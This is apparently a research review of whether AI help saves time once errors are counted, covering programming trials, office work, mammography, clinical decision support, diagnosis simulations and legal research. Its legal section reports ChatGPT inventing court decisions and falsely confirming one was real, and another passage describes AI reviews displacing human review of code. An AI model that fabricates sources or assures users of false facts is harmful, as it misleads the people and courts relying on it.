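| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12x |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | About 1.7x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | About 2.3x |

The professional would have finished sooner without GPT-4o. A model has to win about 28% of comparisons to save as much time as its review takes. Even a model that won every comparison would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the result. After GPT-5.5, further gains in speed depend more on faster checking than on better output.

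More recent scores are harder to use for this purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) switched in July to a chess-style rating from Artificial Analysis, and TechRepublic noticed that the September launch materials for GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval. In late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866. Its two closest rivals were nine and ten points behind, well within the margin of error. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so a rating of 1866 means winning about 82% of comparisons with that model. The rating doesn't show how often Claude would beat a professional. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a second version of GDPval with longer projects, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

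AI will probably succeed less often at work than the 84.9% suggests. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the AI gets no feedback from a client. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also won less often on longer tasks. Appearance seems to matter too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on slides and other formatted files but, as The Decoder (2025) points out, was far behind people on plain text.

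The best model scored just 12% on a harder test in *GDPx*, for which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra led, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering. They think it was a mistake to choose GDPval's fields by their share of the economy. That is a fair complaint from someone tracking the most advanced models, but a property manager would learn more from GDPval because GDPx leaves out real estate.

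Published success rates vary so much that it is worth testing AI on a sample of one's own work. GDPval's method also works on a small scale. A manager can pair last year's human reports with AI versions of the same reports, remove the names, and ask a colleague to pick the better one in each pair and note how long the comparison takes.

### What programmers say

Programmers have used AI heavily for longer than people in most other professions, and many use it without trusting it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 49,009 people between 29 May and 23 June 2025. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 47.1% used AI tools daily and another 17.7% weekly. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that only 33% trusted the accuracy of AI's code, down from 43% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share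 who used AI or planned to rose from 76% to 84%.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents this as reluctance, but it is also what you would expect from programmers who weigh AI's benefits against its errors and the work of checking for them. The expert in the invented example should not trust the accuracy of an AI that gets 30% of reports wrong, but she still gains from using it because she can catch most of its errors with reasonable effort. Falling trust could even be a good sign if programmers were learning from experience how often to check.

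Their other answers fit this explanation fairly well. Of those who used AI agents, 70% said agents saved them time on particular tasks, while 87% of respondents worried about agents' accuracy. Three in four said they would still ask another person for help when they didn't trust an AI's answer. Many complained of code that was "almost right, but not quite", and most spent more time fixing it than they had expected. Code like this makes every part of the formula worse, because it takes longer to check than obviously wrong code and its errors are more likely to be missed.

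None of these answers gives an error rate at which programmers would stop using AI, and the models they were judging are now well over a year old. Our World in Data notes that the respondents aren't a random sample, since frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use from tools used in "your development process" to tools or agents used "in your role at work", so any change since 2025 may partly reflect the new wording.

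## Does AI help save time in programming and office work once errors are counted?

AI now saves many programmers time even after errors are counted, but it increases firms' output of code far more than their output of finished software, because people still have to review and correct what it writes. In the best-known trial, in early 2025, AI made a group of expert programmers slower. AI has improved too much since then for that result to describe today's tools, but the trial is still useful because it counted the time lost to errors and showed that the programmers badly misjudged their own speed. The evidence on office work is thinner.

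### Sixteen programmers and a coin toss

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real jobs their project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job.

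Many field studies count how much code people produce, and AI can raise that count just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. In METR's trial, developers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI for it. They finished 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

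For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, but with AI it took 119. After the trial, they still thought AI had cut it to 80. Among outside experts, machine-learning specialists predicted 62 minutes and economists 61. The measured slowdown of 19% has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so AI probably slowed these 16 developers down, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

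The times include changes that other developers asked for in review, and these projects rarely accept code with mistakes. The 19% therefore already includes most of the time spent finding and fixing the AI's errors.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote instructions, waited for answers (4% of their time), and checked and cleaned up the AI's work (9%). They also sat idle a little more, for unclear reasons. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A rejected suggestion wastes time, because the developer has written the instructions and checked the result but still has to do the work by hand.

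The developers could choose not to use AI on tasks that allowed it, so permission to use it could not have slowed them down if they had known exactly when it would help. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The other four are the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten knowledge about the code that the AI didn't have.

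### The follow-up that some programmers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The last column shows each change in time as an uplift, so a figure below 1x means a slowdown.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
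|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Neither of the later results rules out a slowdown. But METR (2026) believes AI was helping these developers more than the figures indicate, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from it were the most likely to be missing from the data.

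More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, in case he was randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

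A study can greatly underestimate the uplift from AI if developers hold back a few jobs where AI helps most. Suppose they submit jobs that would take 100 hours by hand and take 96 with AI, an uplift of 1.04x. They hold back jobs that would take 20 hours by hand and 5 with AI. Over all their work, AI cuts 120 hours to 101, so the true uplift is 1.19x.

The trial had smaller problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first job had taken. One finished none of the jobs he had to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the data behind METR's overall estimate of a 6% speed-up, and found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Adjusting for the missing people and jobs gave a speed-up of 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose inputs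 that favoured AI.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup. The selection problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer good programmers will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

### Consultants and a misleading case

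In the best-known experiment on office work, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On a business case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called this uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged frontier". A peer-reviewed journal published the study in March 2026, according to D3 (2026), a Harvard research institute.

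The second result matters more if such cases are common. Suppose one in ten of a consultant's tasks is misleading in this way, and AI saves an hour on every task. Over 100 tasks, AI saves 100 hours and adds about two wrong answers. It is worth using unless the harm from each wrong answer outweighs about 50 hours saved. This ignores the better quality of the other work, which also favours using AI.

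GPT-4 is long obsolete, and a case that misled it might be easy for a current model. AI's GDPval scores have risen a lot since GPT-4, so misleading tasks are probably much rarer now, though the remaining ones may be harder to recognise.

### More code than finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked programming work at about 700 firms up to March 2026, comparing those that had adopted AI coding agents with those that had not yet done so. Adoption led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, which are batches of changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the product. The number of finished jobs did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The jobs don't seem to have become longer either.

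Review delayed the extra code. The average pull request took 10.48 days to get through review, compared with 7.03, and received 35% more comments, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers also demanded changes to nearly twice the share of pull requests, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. With 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each, total comments grew by about two-thirds, though AI tools wrote some of them.

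A pull request can spend most of those ten days in a queue, so a longer wait doesn't necessarily mean more work. Firms may have saved some working hours even though they finished hardly any more software, but reviewing and correcting took up part of the time developers saved on writing.

A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found larger gains that shrank in much the same way. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews, so some of the additional software may have had little value.

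In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and gave them unlimited AI tools. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 28 months of the company's records in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their main estimate is that AI itself increased output by a factor of 1.46, though stricter methods put this as low as 1.14. The developers don't appear to have raised their numbers by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

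The company dealt with the review problem largely by having AI do the reviews. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, 11 had no human reviewer. Afterwards there were about 310, of which roughly 99 had none, so the number that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

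The company's records don't clearly show that more errors got through, though we would expect them to. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. But the number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They also had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

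*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less favourable data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers produced more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. AI may still be worth using, because a large percentage increase in something rare may do little harm. The same number of additional incidents could outweigh the benefits for a bank but not for a maker of phone games.

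Some problems appear much later, when somebody has to change the code. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of 441 software projects, AI agents brought 28% to 38% more commits (saved changes to the code). The code also became harder to follow, as a standard measure of its complexity rose by 53% in projects that gave their AI tools no written rules and by 27% in projects that did. This difference is encouraging because writing rules takes little effort, but the rules may explain only part of it, since teams that write them are probably better organised and more careful about other things too.

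### Work that looks finished

Outside programming, few teams formally review documents, and the first person to check one is often the colleague who has to use it. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports a survey of 1,150 US desk workers, 40% of whom had received AI-generated "workslop" in the past month. Each case took them almost two hours to deal with. More than half of respondents admitted to sending workslop at least sometimes. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, respondents thought that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. Most of it came from colleagues at the same level, but 18% went from staff to their managers.

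The survey records people's guesses about other people's work. A recipient may blame AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote unaided, and vague memos already wasted time before ChatGPT. The survey also leaves out good AI-assisted work, which recipients may never notice.

Even if we accept that each piece of workslop takes its reader 1 hour 56 minutes, AI can still save an organisation time. Suppose each AI-written document saves its author 45 minutes. The organisation then loses time overall only if more than 39% of these documents are workslop. But the time saved goes to authors, while readers deal with the workslop, so authors who judge AI only by their own working day have no reason to check its output more carefully.

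Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, blame management rather than the technology, citing growing pressure on employees to use AI. That explanation seems right for documents that a quick check would have improved, but it is less convincing when the sender doesn't know the subject well enough to see what is missing.

### What separates a gain from a loss

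How much AI helps depends partly on how fast someone would be without it. METR's first group lost more time on tasks they knew well, because AI had little left to speed up. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial of 4,867 developers at three large companies in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Most of that gain went to junior staff, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing.

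Experienced developers may still save time with AI. In a SlashData survey, 62% of developers with at least 16 years' experience said AI had cut the time they spent on repetitive work, compared with 42% of those with two years or less, according to ITmedia's *「AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった」 若手が採られない時代に積み上がる「人材負債」* (2026), a Japanese news report. In that newer group, 44% said AI had increased the time. At the company that doubled its output, seniority made no clear difference among engineers. These findings are compatible if long experience helps people direct and check AI, while knowing a particular program very well makes their unaided work hard to improve on. But the evidence that experience helps in this way is weak, because SlashData's figures are self-reported.

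The age and size of the program also matter. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer collections also used more modern programming languages, which may account for some of the difference. An early trial of GitHub's Copilot asked people to write a simple web server from scratch, so they didn't have to understand anyone else's code or fit in with it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that those with AI finished 56% faster.

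The same AI output can save or lose time depending on how strict the standard is. METR's early tests suggested that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main part of a job right but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. The same work would have been enough for a throwaway prototype.

The effects of better models and more practice are harder to separate, because models improve while people gain practice. Chen and Stratton found that older AI assistants, which mainly suggest code as people type, raised the number of pull requests by only about 5%, compared with 23% for agents. At the company with the doubling target, a developer's output rose to 1.5 times its earlier level after three months with AI, and to 2 times that earlier level after nine. Anthropic released better models during those months, so He and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

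METR saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so practice may help only slowly, or may have mattered less with the tools of early 2025. For *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four industrial robot programmers on two days, eight weeks apart. An AI agent didn't make them more productive, except at writing highly repetitive code. Their results with it improved by the second day, but the researchers had also redesigned the agent in between. Experience with AI helped more than experience with robots. Customers' confidentiality rules limited the study to a model that could run on the firm's own server, which was far weaker than the best available.

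A pilot lasting an afternoon or even a week could therefore miss most of the eventual gain. It could also miss most of the extra work for reviewers, who notice a heavier load only once many of their colleagues are using AI.

### How far people misjudge their own speed-up

In METR's first trial, the developers' forecasts of AI's effect were wrong by 43 percentage points, and doing the work barely improved their judgement, since their estimates afterwards were still wrong by 39. They had some general ability to estimate time, as jobs they expected to take longer did tend to take longer. One possible reason for the error is that time seems to pass faster when work feels easier, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort.

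Later self-reports are higher, but so are the true gains, so nobody knows whether people now overestimate the gains by less. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4x and 2x. In retrospect, the median respondent put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3x, although METR was measuring a slowdown among the developers in its own study around that time.

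METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect published work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Some forecasters rely on staff polls at AI companies, which are also self-reports.

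It would be a mistake to correct every estimate of time saved by the same amount. The developers in the first trial thought their work took about two-thirds of the time it really took. If someone making an error of that size believes a 20-hour job now takes 2 hours, it really takes 3, and AI is clearly worth using. If she believes a 60-minute job now takes 48 minutes, it really takes 71, and she is losing time without knowing it. A small gain that people perceive but haven't measured may not exist, so it is worth timing the work before a firm relies on that gain to buy software or cut staff. The measurement has to include the time colleagues spend reviewing and using the result.

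## Is AI help worth its errors in medicine and law?

One large trial, in which a radiologist still read every image, suggests that AI help is worth its errors in breast cancer screening. In general practice, AI has helped clinicians make fewer mistakes, but nobody has yet shown that their patients recover better. Lawyers can save a lot of time with AI, provided they look up every case it cites.

An error that gets through does more harm in medicine and law than in most programming or office work. A software company can usually repair a fault after release, but a missed tumour keeps growing, and a client may lose a lawsuit because of a badly researched brief. As with the accountant's reports, these stakes favour using AI if fewer errors get through with it than without it.

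### A second reader for mammograms

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether AI could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

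| Result | Two radiologists | One or two radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer who had a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Invasive cancers found between screenings | 89 | 75 |

Radiologists with AI missed a smaller share of cancers and raised no more false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that they also had 44% less to read, according to an earlier analysis of the same trial. Most mammograms must therefore have had one reader instead of two.

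Cancers found between screenings are the trial's best measure of harm, because the women who had them had been told their last screening was clear. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and they only just succeeded. Their result doesn't establish that AI prevents these cancers, and it doesn't cover deaths.

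The extra cancers that AI helped to find are also hard to interpret. The AI group had 53,043 women and the other group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Combined with the rates above, this implies that screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Some of the remaining 60 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI brought treatment forward. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, which would make her treatment unnecessary. We can't tell from these figures how many there were of each.

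Cancer is rare among the women who attend screening, so false alarms outnumber the cancers found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI called back 22 women in every 1,000 and found cancer in about six of them, one more than radiologists without AI. If AI had raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, ten more healthy women would have come back for tests for each extra cancer found. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, on screening in Germany, lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of a false alarm.

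Radiologists behave differently when cancer is common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it, while false alarms fell from 33% of the healthy women to 14%. In ordinary screening, the same images had led to false alarms for only 2% of the healthy women. A test with many sick patients is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform where few people are ill.

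### Diagnosing simulated patients

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's tests of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on patients who were all ill. MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. One language model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who looks for cheaper tests. Another AI holds the patient's file and reveals a finding only when asked. A third compares the answer with the published diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same care.

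The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could use reference materials. In the 2025 version of the study, physicians couldn't look anything up, and they got 20% right on a smaller set of New England Journal of Medicine cases.

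The underlying language models account for most of the accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short instruction, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The simulated panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of testing by roughly $3,000, from $8,400 per case. The panel made no significant difference on the emergency cases.

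The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because a generalist would normally call in a specialist for cases like these. It also leaves out much of what makes real diagnosis difficult, such as examining a frightened patient or deciding whether a vague answer matters. If MAI-DxO ordered a test that the real patient never had, the AI holding the file made up a plausible result. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the emergency cases included only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records are wrong as often, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly would still lose marks on nearly a fifth of them.

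The absence of healthy patients matters most for everyday use. Suppose 1% of people with a certain symptom have a rare disease, and an AI detects it in 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 people with the symptom, it would find eight of the ten who have the disease and send 99 who don't for further tests. A study like Microsoft's could measure the 80% but not the 99 false alarms, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

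An AI scored MAI-DxO's answers without a doctor checking them first, and the study didn't measure patient outcomes. It is good evidence that AI can suggest diagnoses a generalist would miss, which is useful to a doctor who is stuck. An earlier study, published in Science in April 2026, found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on cases, including real ones from a Boston emergency department, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Microsoft now plans to have consenting patients at the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

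### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses AI to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. A tool called AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer still makes every decision. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, offers optional advice in yellow, and interrupts with a red warning if something looks dangerous.

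Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares almost 40,000 visits in early 2025 by clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI, and a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

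Going by these figures, clinicians without AI made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, compared with about 49% for those with AI. For diagnosis, the rates were about 35% and 29%. Treatment here includes patient advice and follow-up plans, so many of the treatment errors were probably harmless. Still, an AI that makes mistakes can be very useful when care without it is this uneven.

The tool also missed many errors. When its final rating of the treatment was green, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. In one case it did not flag a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Penda staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had caused harm.

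Clinicians also had to act on the warnings. In the first weeks, those with the tool left a serious problem unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see any warnings. The rate fell to 20% after Penda made the software faster, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with one another. An infant died during those early weeks after the tool had issued several red warnings, including one to give oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

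The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. AI prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, so preventing each error took roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time, though the same minutes also prevented other kinds of errors. That is little time to spend preventing a dangerous prescription, but a lot to spend preventing a forgotten piece of advice.

The evidence for the fall in errors has weaknesses. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts people to write longer ones, so some visits may have received better ratings without the patient getting better care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse the results.

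Patients' own reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients may also be poor judges of their treatment, since those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones.

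A second trial, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, made patients' health its main measure. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others, ReachMD reports. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 Penda clinics, and that its researchers concluded the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

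This is a disappointing result, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. If treatment failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would have dropped from 2.0% to about 1.7%. With around 100 failures in each group, chance could produce a larger difference. epocrates reports that detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit a clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool changes few outcomes, though it can matter a great deal to those few patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult led her to refer an infant whose heart sounded abnormal. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

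### Invented cases in court

Language models can invent court decisions, including the judges and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether the cases existed. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers are responsible for making sure their filings are accurate.

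Others made the same mistake despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, and by the end of 2025 it contained several hundred. The decisions show that many lawyers skip the quick check that would catch these inventions. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI and some inventions must have gone unnoticed.

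Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, looking each one up takes three minutes, and there is a one in ten chance that at least one is invented. Checking them all takes an hour, which is worthwhile if an invented case would cause the lawyer and client a combined loss equivalent to more than ten hours of work. A fine, a damaged reputation and a weakened case will nearly always add up to more than that.

A real case that the AI describes wrongly is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read the decision. Legal research tools reduce the number of invented cases by searching a database of real ones before answering, but they still get the law wrong. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put about 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that didn't support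 their answer, 17% to 33% of the time. GPT-4, without a legal database, did so 43% of the time.

Those tools are long out of date. In a 2025 test of US legal research by the evaluation company Vals AI, three specialised tools and ChatGPT all scored higher than a group of lawyers. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't show how much the technology improved. The lawyers' lower score still matters, because a client whose lawyer refuses to use AI also gets research with errors.

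AI can save a lot of time in legal work. In a 2025 randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both systems raised the students' productivity by between 34% and 140% on five of the six tasks, and generally improved the quality of their work. Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent AI, which searches legal sources, submitted about as much of it as students without AI. No client's case depended on the work, so the trial can't show how often such mistakes would have caused harm.

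### Second checks and false alarms

How much AI's errors matter depends on what happens around it, as well as on how often it is wrong.

| Use of AI | How common is the problem it looks for? | What does a false alarm cost? | Was there already a second check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | Cancer in 7 or 8 of every 1,000 women | A return visit, worry and sometimes an invasive test | Yes, another radiologist |
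| Reviewing visits at Penda | Treatment errors in more than half of unaided visits | Usually a few moments of the clinician's time | Only automatic reminders for some conditions |
| Diagnosing difficult cases | Every patient in the test was ill | Nobody measured it | Specialists, in normal practice |
| Preparing court filings | Unknown | A few minutes spent looking up a real case | Yes, the opposing lawyer and the judge |

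Screening already used two readers, so the Swedish trial could replace one with AI and keep the other. At Penda, the AI was added to the clinician's usual work, so it could do harm only by wasting time or by leading a clinician to abandon a good decision. AI is riskier when it does the work first and a busy person is supposed to check it, because it can then introduce errors that nobody would have made unaided. Legal drafting with AI usually works this way. In court, the opposing lawyer provides a second check, but this doesn't protect the client, because a lawyer who finds an invented case will use it against them.

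Responsibility is also clearer in law. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its errors, whatever tool produced them. A doctor is generally responsible for the treatment she chooses, but a hospital that required her to use the software, or the company that made it, may share the blame. This uncertainty can lead one doctor to ignore a correct warning because she trusts her own judgement, and another to follow a mistaken one because overruling it would look worse if the patient were harmed.

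Supporters of wider AI use point to how often professionals err without it. Swedish radiologists working in pairs missed about a quarter of the cancers that came to light by the time of the next screening. Many places also have too few professionals. Radiologists are in short supply, and the Swedish trial's researchers argue that this strengthens the case for AI, according to ecancer. Waiting until AI is nearly perfect would leave patients with today's error rates, or with no care at all.

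That argument supports a tool only if the tool improves on the realistic alternative, which may be simpler than AI. Before AI Consult, Penda used fixed decision trees that reminded clinicians what to do for common conditions. Within a year, and with other efforts to improve quality, the share of care that followed official guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. A clinic with little money might start with decision trees, though they cover far fewer conditions than a language model does.

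The case for restraint is strongest when patients use AI without a qualified person to check its answers. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots to diagnose themselves or decide how urgently they need care. He argues that clinicians are still better at diagnosing from incomplete and disorganised information. In a randomised study he cites, members of the public who consulted a chatbot about a described illness identified the condition no more often than people who used other sources. The models did well when researchers gave them the full description, but members of the public left out important details or misread the replies.

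This advice is sensible for someone who can see a doctor tomorrow, but less helpful to someone who can't see one at all and will otherwise guess or ask a neighbour. Newer models may also be better at prompting people for the details they leave out. A hospital that already has specialists on call can wait for trials that follow patients long enough to count deaths and complications. In a district without a doctor, waiting can itself harm patients, and it might be reasonable to start with a nurse who has an AI tool and a telephone line to a distant physician.

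## Why does checking AI output still take knowledge of the field?

Someone new to a field can check an AI report's arithmetic and look up its sources, but will usually miss a false claim that sounds right or an important omission. Experts catch more of these errors. But they also accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice, so when AI is more accurate than the expert, overruling it can make the result worse. A slower problem is that people learn to check work by doing it, and AI now does much of the work that used to train them.

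### Errors that read well

Readers who can't judge a text's content tend to judge its style instead. This works fairly well with human authors, since somebody who writes clearly and in detail about kidney disease has probably studied it. It works less well with language models, because they write just as clearly when they are wrong.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by an AI. Physicians had graded the AI's answers for accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from the AI, and they rated its inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Many said they would follow the bad advice. The AI was an early model, and a current one would give far fewer bad answers, but a lower error rate doesn't make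 the remaining errors easier to recognise.

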